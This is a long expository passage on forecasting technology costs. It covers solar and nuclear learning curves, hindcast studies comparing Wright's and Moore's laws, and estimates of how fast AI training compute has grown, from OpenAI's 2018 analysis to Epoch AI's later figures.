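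The German law cut the rate for new installations by 5% each year, assuming that costs would fall at a similar pace. But in the middle of the decade, a shortage of purified silicon kept panel prices up. Prices then fell much faster than 5% a year, so new owners earned unexpectedly high returns and installations soared. Germany, despite its limited sunshine, installed about half of the world's new solar capacity in 2009. The government made several extra cuts to the rate and tied later reductions to the amount of capacity people were installing, so that a boom would lower the rate automatically. American export officials had never adopted a similar adjustment for their computer thresholds.

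Germany committed tens of billions of euros to solar panels installed in the law's first decade. The IEA's estimate for the whole world was of the same order of magnitude, although it covered only modules and the German payments covered entire installations. German customers paid for a fall in cost that benefited buyers everywhere, and most of the manufacturing moved to China.

The learning curve did very well as a forecast. The world passed the IEA's break-even volume of 200 gigawatts in 2015, the year the agency had projected under its faster growth rate. Modules cost about 60 to 70 cents a watt that year, or 40 to 50 cents in late-1990s money, compared with the IEA's break-even price of 50 cents.

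Since then prices have dropped faster than the curve. Cumulative capacity reached about 2,200 gigawatts by the end of 2024, and at a 20% learning rate the price of a module should by then have fallen from 65 cents to about 30 cents. In 2025 Chinese factories were selling modules for around 10 cents. Some of that gap reflects a glut, with many manufacturers selling at a loss. Exports also received a tax rebate, which China announced in January 2026 that it would end in April. A learning curve fitted to prices can therefore overstate how far costs have come down.

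Battery prices have also fallen. In its December 2025 survey, the research firm BloombergNEF found that lithium-ion battery packs averaged $108 per kilowatt-hour, down 8% from the year before, and that packs for stationary storage averaged $70, down 45%. Cheaper batteries matter for solar power because cheap panels alone do not guarantee cheap electricity in the evening. Modules are now a minor part of the cost of a solar farm, and midday electricity is worth less where many solar farms are selling it.

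### Official projections

The learning curve in the IEA's book implied that solar power could become cheap within fifteen years. Yet the agency's annual projections repeatedly showed growth levelling off. In 2010 its main scenario had the world reaching 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, but this happened around the beginning of 2015. Wagenvoort (2026) writes in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most critical to cutting emissions.

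The models behind international climate assessments also underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of the annual fall in the investment cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a fall of 23%, while the actual fall was about 80%.

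Modellers call such figures projections rather than forecasts because they depend on assumptions about policy. That is only a partial defence, since many of the scenarios assumed ambitious climate policy and rapid innovation. Many of the models included a learning curve, but their builders had added limits, such as a floor below which costs could never fall and a maximum speed of construction. Without limits, a model with perfect foresight, in which building more panels makes them cheaper, would project faster construction than any real industry could achieve. But real prices repeatedly fell below the assumed floors.

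Way and colleagues dropped the floors and put the uncertainty into the learning curve itself. For each year, their model calculates

change in log cost = −b × (change in log cumulative production) + random shock

and carries about a fifth of each year's shock into the next. The size of the shocks comes from the technology's own history, so a short or erratic record produces a wide range of possible costs. The model can also produce rising costs. Way and colleagues applied it to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, and simulated many possible futures for the world's energy system up to 2070.

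"Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition" (2022) compared a fast transition, which replaces fossil fuels by about 2050, with keeping much the same energy system as today. The fast transition had roughly an 80% chance of being cheaper, even without counting the damage from climate change. Its expected saving was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and about $5 trillion at 5%. In 2050, electricity grids would cost $140 billion a year more under the fast transition, but the total cost of the energy system would be lower, at $5.9 trillion against $6.3 trillion.

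The 80% figure assumes that the panels, turbines and batteries are built. Way and colleagues chose growth paths that looked plausible from past trends rather than forecasting deployment, and they said that governments would probably need to support demand for another decade. Their model also assumes that planners keep buying a technology that does worse than expected. Real planners would switch to something else, so the model probably overstates how badly the fast transition could go.

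The choice of technologies has the opposite effect. Way and colleagues selected the four partly because they had strong records of progress, which do not guarantee further progress. Coal plants would have met the same criterion in 1970, just before their construction costs began to rise. The case is weakest for electrolysers, because their data series was short and volatile and the reported cost of installing them outside China rose in the early 2020s. None of this makes continued progress in solar power or batteries unlikely, but the 80% estimate depends on a model whose main inputs the researchers had to choose.

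### The demand forecasts behind nuclear power

Nuclear planners in the early 1970s relied on trends in demand and cost. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year since the Second World War, and utilities ordered reactors assuming this would continue. Growth at that rate would have increased demand sixfold from 1973 to 2000, but demand only doubled. The Atomic Energy Commission had expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, and the country had 104.

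In France, doubling every ten years was also the customary planning rule. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, reports that the state utility EDF at first expected the country to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2000, from 80 ordinary reactors and 20 fast breeders, which produce new fuel as they run. An official commission in 1973 was more cautious, but still much too high:

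| Year | Forecast in 1973 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 400 TWh | 300 TWh |
| 2000 | 750 TWh | 430 TWh |

France kept ordering five or six reactors a year in the late 1970s, after demand growth had slowed, and ended up with more capacity than it needed. However, once oil prices jumped in 1973, the government also wanted reactors to reduce the country's dependence on imported oil, a reason that did not depend on demand growing by 7%.

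### French reactors and negative learning

The French nuclear programme should have been the most likely to follow a learning curve, because a single utility built 58 pressurized water reactors, the most common type, in large batches of similar design under stable regulation. At a 20% learning rate, the cost per kilowatt would have fallen by 59% as capacity grew from 4 to 64 gigawatts.

EDF did not publish what each reactor cost, so Grubler estimated it from annual construction spending in a government report released in 2000. He divided each year's spending by the amount of capacity under construction, using each reactor's start and finish dates and assuming that spending peaks partway through construction. In 1998 francs, a kilowatt of capacity cost about 4,200 in 1974, 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. For the last four reactors it cost about 14,500, roughly 3.5 times the 1974 figure.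 Across 24 combinations of assumptions, the increase ranged from threefold to 4.2-fold. The journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), is subtitled "A case of negative learning by doing".

Construction times also lengthened as the designs changed:

| Reactor size | Number built | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|
| 900 MW | 34 | 63–67 months |
| 1,300 MW, first series | 8 | 78 months |
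| 1,300 MW, second series | 12 | 90 months |
| 1,500 MW | 4 | 126 months |

EDF wanted larger reactors because it expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt, but the larger designs complicated construction sites and caused technical problems that took time to fix. French industry and the atomic energy agency also wanted to replace the American design they had licensed with a French one, which meant giving up much of what the builders had learned. Grubler considers these choices a more important cause of rising costs than safety improvements. After overestimating demand, EDF also stretched out construction to keep its skilled workforce together, so its error in forecasting demand worsened its error in forecasting costs.

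A later French study, *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used figures that the national audit office published in 2012. It found a smaller overall cost increase and some learning among reactors of the same size and type. This fits Grubler's explanation fairly well, since a builder who keeps changing the product loses experience each time.

The French nuclear programme achieved much of what the government wanted, even without the falling construction costs that its planners had counted on. Domestic nuclear power came to supply more than three quarters of the country's electricity. Grubler puts its average cost at about 3 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in 2008 money.

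### Reactors in other countries

Early research on nuclear costs focused mainly on France and the United States, which left open whether they were typical. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, gathered data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They found that costs had risen much less in many places than in the United States and had fallen continuously in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute, the research group where two of them worked, points out that South Korea began by importing large reactors and that one utility designs, builds and owns all the country's reactors.

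Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected to nearly every part of this. The 349 figures are "overnight" costs, meaning what a reactor would cost if it could be built in one night, so they exclude interest during construction. Excluding interest understates cost growth when later reactors take longer to build. If spending is even and the interest rate is 5%, interest adds about 14% to the cost of a reactor that takes 63 months and 32% to one that takes 126. The objection is correct, but interest explains little of the more than threefold increase in French costs. Grubler's spending figures already include it, and by this calculation the added interest from longer construction would account for a rise of only about 15%.

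Their criticism of the sample matters more. Some of the early cost declines came from small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and 1960s, which tell us little about large modern ones. For reactors built since about 1970, Koomey and colleagues found falling costs only in South Korea, where the utility supplied the figures and no outsider had audited them. They also complained that the data were secret, though the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download on its page.

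Both sides agree that nuclear power has no single learning rate, which is the point that matters most for forecasting. Regulation, industry structure and the choice of design affect costs so much that one country's record is a poor guide to another's. In a more recent example, Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that China had halved its construction costs over two decades and then kept them stable, which they attribute to standard designs, domestic suppliers and steady regulation. This variation between countries also weakens Way and colleagues' finding that a transition based mainly on nuclear power would cost $25 trillion more than keeping the present system, because a worldwide average trend in reactor costs combines countries that have little in common.

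### Why American reactors cost more

Stricter rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island added to the costs and delays of American reactors. The accident is the usual explanation for the reactors' rising cost, but Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of the country's cancelled nuclear projects had been abandoned before it happened.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of American plants by item to see which costs had grown. Later plants built to an existing design usually cost more than the first. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from items other than reactor hardware, such as engineering services and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only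 part of that increase. At recent plants, workers completed some tasks up to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's estimates assumed.

Most of these costs arise on the building site. A solar factory makes millions of nearly identical panels and can correct a mistake within days, whereas a reactor crew may finish one unit in a decade, at a new site and with new subcontractors. Koomey and colleagues consider this difference between factory and site production fundamental. It probably matters a great deal for solar and nuclear power, but it doesn't provide a general rule for predicting learning rates. Way and colleagues cite evidence that modularity explains only a small part of the variation in how quickly technologies improve.

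### Coal

Coal power followed a third pattern. The earliest American plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. According to McNerney and colleagues, average efficiency had risen more than tenfold by the 1960s, which steadily reduced the fuel cost of each kilowatt-hour. Efficiency then levelled off at 32% to 34%. The physical limit for the steam cycle of a typical modern plant is about 46%, and the boiler, turbine and generator lose nearly a third of that. Hotter steam would raise the limit, but the necessary materials cost more than the fuel they would save.

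With efficiency flat, fuel cost depended mainly on the price of coal. McNerney and colleagues explain that this price has no trend because coal is traded. If everyone could see that coal would be cheaper next year, sellers would compete to sell it now and the price would fall at once. Mining methods have improved greatly, but companies have used up the easiest deposits and have to dig less accessible ones.

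In calculations of learning investment, coal or gas usually sets the price that the new technology has to beat. The IEA assumes that this break-even price is constant, which is reasonable as a long-run average, but a subsidy programme lasts only ten or twenty years, and fuel prices can stay high or low for much of that time.

### Would costs have fallen anyway?

The case for a learning investment requires that subsidised purchases caused the fall in cost. The economist William Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that a learning curve cannot establish this. Some progress comes from outside the industry, for example from university research or better materials developed for other products. It lowers the price, the lower price increases sales, and an analyst then sees costs falling as production rises. If outside progress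 cuts costs at a rate h and cumulative production grows at a rate g, the exponent of the fitted curve is

fitted b = true b + h/g

so the curve overstates learning whenever there is any outside progress at all.

If cumulative production grows by 25% a year and costs fall by 7% a year, the apparent learning rate is 20%. If half of the fall would have happened anyway, the true learning rate is only about 11%. A government that pays to double cumulative production then reduces costs by 11%, and could have had another 11% free by waiting three years. Nordhaus also warned that economic models that choose the cheapest mix of technologies will favour those with the most exaggerated learning rates.

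Separating the effect of accumulated production on costs from that of a trend over time requires a case in which production rose for reasons unrelated to price. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer used American military production in the Second World War, when the army ordered what it needed regardless of changes in cost. In a 2022 paper, they attributed the fall in costs about equally to the two effects. Wartime aircraft and guns differ greatly from solar panels, so the even split may not apply to solar, but the result suggests that both effects are real and large.

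Way and colleagues repeated their calculations with costs that fall over time regardless of production, and the fast transition still cost less. Their conclusion that clean energy will probably be cheap therefore survives Nordhaus's criticism. The result is less useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise more solar panels, because that decision depends partly on whether producing more panels lowers their cost.

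Nemet's *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* models the cost of a solar module using measurable factors. In the version he published in 2006, larger factories explained 43% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001, more efficient modules 30% and cheaper silicon 12%. Little of this came from workers and managers getting better with practice. Many of the efficiency records came from universities and government laboratories, and solar manufacturers benefited from silicon that the chip industry had learned to purify. Subsidies had the most influence on factory size, because a company builds a large plant only if it expects to sell the output. A twenty-year purchase guarantee could create that expectation before the industry gained any more experience.

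Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik extended the analysis in 2018 to the 97% fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012. Research and development contributed most in the earlier years, and larger factories became much more important after 2001, as the German market grew. They credited about 60% of the decline to policies that expanded the market. They included private companies' research in that share because they reasoned that a growing market motivated it. Companies would have done some of that research without subsidies, so 60% is better read as a high estimate. Even half that share would be a substantial return on Germany's spending, though most of the benefit went to people who never paid the surcharge.

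## How often trend lines hold across many technologies

People tend to remember extreme cases, such as the falling cost of solar panels and the rising cost of nuclear reactors, so famous examples can't show how often an ordinary trend holds. Researchers have therefore gathered data on dozens of technologies and tested the trends with hindcasts. A hindcast forecasts the later years of a series using only the earlier ones, then compares the forecast with what happened.

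### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to memory chips, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted six formulas to the early part of each series, forecast the rest, and repeated this for many different starting years.

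One of the six formulas was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, the learning curve, which relates cost to cumulative production. Goddard's formula uses annual production instead, on the theory that costs fall because production grows in scale. The other three were a lagged version of Wright's law and two combinations of these formulas.

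Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods. Adding terms to the formulas did not improve the forecasts. Nordhaus's combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. That result is consistent with Nordhaus's argument that such data can't separate the effects of learning from those of outside progress.

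Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium and refined sugar were among the easiest to forecast.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran a similar comparison on 51 technologies and found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. Even that small advantage is overstated, because Wright's law requires a figure for future production, and the hindcasts used the true one, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Lafond and colleagues concluded that if things carry on as usual, Moore's law is just as good for predicting costs in a given year and more convenient.

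### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Sahal explained the near-tie in 1979 by showing that when cumulative production grows exponentially, a cost that follows a learning curve also falls at a steady rate over time. If cost falls at a rate μ and cumulative production grows at a rate r, the learning curve's exponent b is μ/r. In Lafond and colleagues' solar data, μ is 0.121 and r is 0.318, so b should be 0.38. Fitting the learning curve directly also gives 0.38, which is a learning rate of 23%.

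The equivalence requires cumulative production to grow smoothly, which seems a lot to ask of real industries with their booms and slumps. But cumulative production is a running total, and one bad year hardly changes it. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate rule for how much smoother the total is:

volatility of cumulative production ≈ volatility of annual production × √tanh(g/2)

Here g is the average growth rate of production. For an industry growing by 10% a year, the multiplier is about 0.22, so swings of 20 percentage points in the growth of annual production become swings of about 4.5 points in the growth of cumulative production. The smoothing was even stronger for many chemicals. For phenol, growth in annual production typically varied by 5.5 points, and growth in cumulative production by 0.4 points.

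The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative solar production grew half as fast as before, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by about 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know which law is right. Nagy and colleagues could not determine this because their database had too few technologies whose production did not grow exponentially.

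Lafond and colleagues cite research by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. That favours Moore's law, whereas the evidence from wartime production suggests that experience accounted for about half of the fall in costs.

Forecasters who trust learning curves must decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that models with the same learning rate gave materially different costs depending on how far experience was assumed to spread between regions and designs.

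### How forecast errors grow

Nagy and colleagues measured forecast errors, and Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for predicting their size. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk that changes each year by an average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the past m yearly changes, which requires m + 1 years of data. The forecast for the logarithm of cost τ years ahead is its latest value plus τ times that average.

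The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks arrive every year and add up. Each has a variance of K², so τ of them have a variance of τK².
- The estimated drift is slightly off, because past shocks affected it too. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m.

Adding these together gives

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

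The two parts of the uncertainty are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as there are past changes. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true slope.

Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes for solar modules, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the central forecast for 2023 was 0.82 × e^(−1.0), or about 30 cents. The bracketed term in the formula is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0, and its square root is 3.6. Multiplying by K gives a standard deviation of 0.54 in the logarithm, or a factor of 1.7 either way. The price therefore had about a two in three chance of landing between 18 and 52 cents, and a 95% chance of landing between 10 and 89 cents. The 95% range includes the 2013 price, so 33 years of fairly steady decline were not enough to rule out a decade with no decline.

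For a five-year forecast, the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10 with five past changes and 5 + 25/30 = 5.8 with thirty. The typical error scales with the square root of the bracket, so six times as much history reduces it by only 24%, because more history does not reduce the error from future shocks. Extra history helps more with longer forecasts. The table shows the typical error, expressed as a factor, for a technology as volatile as solar modules.

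| Years ahead | From 5 past changes | From 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

These figures treat K as known, but it is estimated from past changes. If there are only five changes, allowing for the uncertainty in K doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated K. With thirty changes, the error rises by about 7%.

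The top row is the encouraging one for rule writers because, even with little historical data, an official who revises a figure every two years faces a much smaller error than one who fixes it for ten years.

### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each based on only five past changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. Shocks were correlated from year to year, so years of unusually fast progress tended to cluster, as did slow years, and errors accumulated instead of cancelling out.

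Farmer and Lafond added a term for this and set it to match the errors they had observed, so the match in overall size is unsurprising. The more impressive result is that a single value, used for every technology, fit well at nearly all twenty horizons.

With the correction, the 95% range for solar modules in 2023 widens to 7 cents to $1.29. For 2025, the central forecast is 25 cents, with a range of 5 cents to $1.27. The actual Chinese price in 2025 was around 10 cents (about 7 cents in 2013 dollars), which is inside the corrected range and at the lower edge of the uncorrected one.

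Longer histories improved the forecasts about as much as they would be expected to if each technology had a stable rate of progress. This is perhaps the best evidence for trend laws, since old data would mislead forecasters if rates kept changing. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to ruin the forecasts as a group. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this.

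Technologies that improved faster also did so more erratically, with K rising almost in proportion to the rate of improvement across the 53 technologies. The cost of sequencing DNA fell by an average of 57% a year, with a K of 0.83 over 13 years of data. For a trend like that, even the simple formula forecasts a 67-fold fall over five years, with a two in three chance that the actual fall is between 7-fold and 600-fold. That range is so wide that the forecast is of little use for choosing a number, even though the trend is clear.

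### Forecasts that people published

Hindcasts test formulas under tidy conditions. Some researchers have instead gone back to old reports and checked what forecasters really wrote.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecast dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

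Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait for the event was within 30% of the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed this test, but only 14% of longer ones did.

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a far better record for military forecasts. Ten Army scientists judged the accuracy of 81 predictions about 2020, taken from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

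Most of the gap between 14% and 76% may come from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any country had a tested prototype, and they gave partial credit. They also asked only whether it existed by 2020, so a weapon predicted in 1996 to exist by 2020 would count as a success if it appeared in 2005. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, it would be a miss of 15 years. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they did not count important technologies the forecasters failed to predict.

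Their scores varied by subject, averaging 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had found a similar split in a hundred forecasts that Kahn and Wiener made in 1967. About 80% of those on computers and communication came true, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that computing already had sustained trends in cost and capability by 1967. This is in slight tension with the hindcasts, in which fast-moving technologies had the largest errors. But predicting that computers will become cheap enough for some use is much easier than predicting their price in a given year.

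*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended Fye and colleagues' work to subjects such as energy and population. Trend analysis was again more accurate than expert opinion, but this time forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten. Mullins found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but could verify only 435 of them.

Mullins did this work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser (2019), also at Open Philanthropy, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was hard to learn much from any of these studies. Old forecasts are often too vague to score. One from 1964 gave 1972 to 1988 as the period for "reliable weather forecasts" but did not define "reliable". Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Researchers usually had no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so a high score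 may only mean that the questions were easy. Hindcasts avoid these particular problems because a formula gives a definite number and a stated range.

### Experts against models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' predictions of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with what Moore's and Wright's laws would have predicted from the data available at the time. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Farmer and Lafond cite an older failure, in which American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

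Both experts and models underestimated progress in almost every technology that Meng and colleagues examined, probably because widespread policy support had changed the energy sector. Farmer and Lafond found a slight bias in the other direction, so neither result is a safe basis for adjusting every forecast up or down. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that the study covered one period and a group of related technologies. Because the six technologies benefit from the same climate policies, their results are closer to one test than to six independent tests.

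A new technology has no past data to extrapolate, so forecasters still need experts, though it may help to ask them easier questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each project must be customized. The forecaster then uses a learning rate from similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

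### Which technologies get measured

All of these datasets over-represent technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excluded products that failed within a few years. Lafond and colleagues say their data came from learning curves in earlier publications and are not a representative sample.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each full series, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave out nuclear power. They checked their results by removing technologies at random, but only from the 53 that remained. The error formula might have held without the filter, since it also works for flat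 series, but the tests can't show what share of promising technologies later become cheaper.

Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the remaining 53 technologies as chemicals, and many of those series come from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the cost of making plastics. About a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts come from a single 79-year series on American milk, though giving each technology equal weight did not change the results much.

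Nearly all the series measure costs. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production was more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend, as internet traffic did in the 1990s. Like production, training compute is a quantity, and it depends on how much developers choose to spend, so an error range calibrated on costs may be too narrow for it.

These hindcasts don't test whether a measure keeps the same meaning over time. Nagy and colleagues chose products whose unit stayed roughly the same, but they note that a transistor today may perform quite differently from an early one. A hindcast of computing speed in the 1990s would have been accurate, but forecasting the speed of a single computer would not have warned export officials that computers could be linked into clusters.

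## The doubling time of AI training compute

OpenAI's post *AI and compute* reported in May 2018 that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold rise. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, quoted an early version of the post that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and used an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, which would have produced a 12-fold rise.

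### How OpenAI drew the line

OpenAI's full analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, uses results that were fairly well known, took a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. The trend line runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

The researchers counted operations where they could. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and processing one image took about 0.75 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 1.5 billion operations. Learning from an image takes about three times as many operations as processing it, so the total is just under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Otherwise, they estimated the total from the hardware and the training time. AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. If the chips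 ran at a third of their maximum speed, the total is also about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough to calculate the doubling time. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, and a threefold error in the first or last estimate would add or remove fewer than two, changing the doubling time from 3.4 months to 3.1 or 3.7.

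The choice of systems mattered much more. OpenAI separately listed some important results that had needed little compute, including the first transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based. Training it took about a 20,000th of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero.

Most of the growth came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. Training runs typically used one to eight chips until 2014, and large ones used 10 to 100 by 2016. OpenAI thought this could continue for several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold each year. At constant prices, that rate would raise a $5 million hardware cost to $1 trillion in five years.

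OpenAI's advice to governments was modest. In its 2018 post, it called for work on safety and malicious use to start early. In a 2019 update, it suggested more public funding for academic AI research, since some of it was becoming too expensive for universities. Congress soon set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics shared computing. Neither idea depended on a precise doubling time, because universities can't keep up with compute growth of either fourfold or elevenfold a year.

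CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) later used the trend to support a different policy, arguing that governments can use access to compute to govern AI. It opens with a 350-million-fold rise in training compute over 13 years, which averages 4.5-fold a year, well below the rate OpenAI reported.

### A trend that would outgrow the economy

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) soon estimated that the growth could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years before experiments became unaffordable. The forum essay *On AI and Compute* discusses another concern, raised by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. If recent progress had taken that much extra computing, then better methods deserved less of the credit, and progress might slow once the spending did. The essay replies that by then AI systems might already have more computing power than a human brain.

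*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated the cost of training runs on the trend line. It used Google's cloud rates and assumed that the chips always ran at full speed, which kept the estimates low. A run on the line at the end of 2021 would have cost about $450 million.

| What the largest run would cost as much as | Cost | Date on the trend line |
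|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the United States produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

Even if a dollar had bought twice as much compute every two years, the last date would have moved only to May 2027. Chip supply was also a problem. By the end of 2025, training one model on the trend line would have required every AI chip in the world's data centres for three years. If the chip count were ten times too low, that point would have come only a year later.

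Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, and thought it might already have done so. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. They were right about the break. They also estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4, a hundred times the size of GPT-3, would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which was fairly close to later estimates of about half that for the real model.

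Their policy advice has a more mixed record. They told governments to concentrate on attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute, and they wanted the National AI Research Resource to teach skills as well as provide machines. Better methods did become very important, but developers kept spending heavily on compute, even though CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a $100 million run would take about 14 years to equal American GDP, so a budget limit that looked imminent in 2022 was still far off. Still, no public research resource could have kept pace, because costs growing at that rate rise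 about 190-fold in six years.

### Slower estimates

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues assembled a larger dataset of 123 notable systems. They found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since, a fourfold rise each year. For a separate group of very large models that began to appear in late 2015, the doubling time was about ten months.

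In 2024 Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, repeated the analysis with three times as much data. It recommended summarizing the growth in training compute as four- to fivefold a year, though the rate depended on which models it counted.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| The ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
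| The ten largest, with AlphaGo | After 2018 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| The ten largest, without AlphaGo | After 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| The ten largest language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

"AlphaGo" here means two versions of the Go program, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. OpenAI's trend line ended at one of them. Epoch AI treats both as outliers because including them makes compute growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

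Training compute for language models grew almost as fast as OpenAI's trend line, but from a low base. Once language models caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind, around 2020, that growth slowed to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI tentatively offers a similar explanation for the whole field before 2018. Experiments had been small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters. If so, OpenAI extrapolated from a temporary period of catching up.

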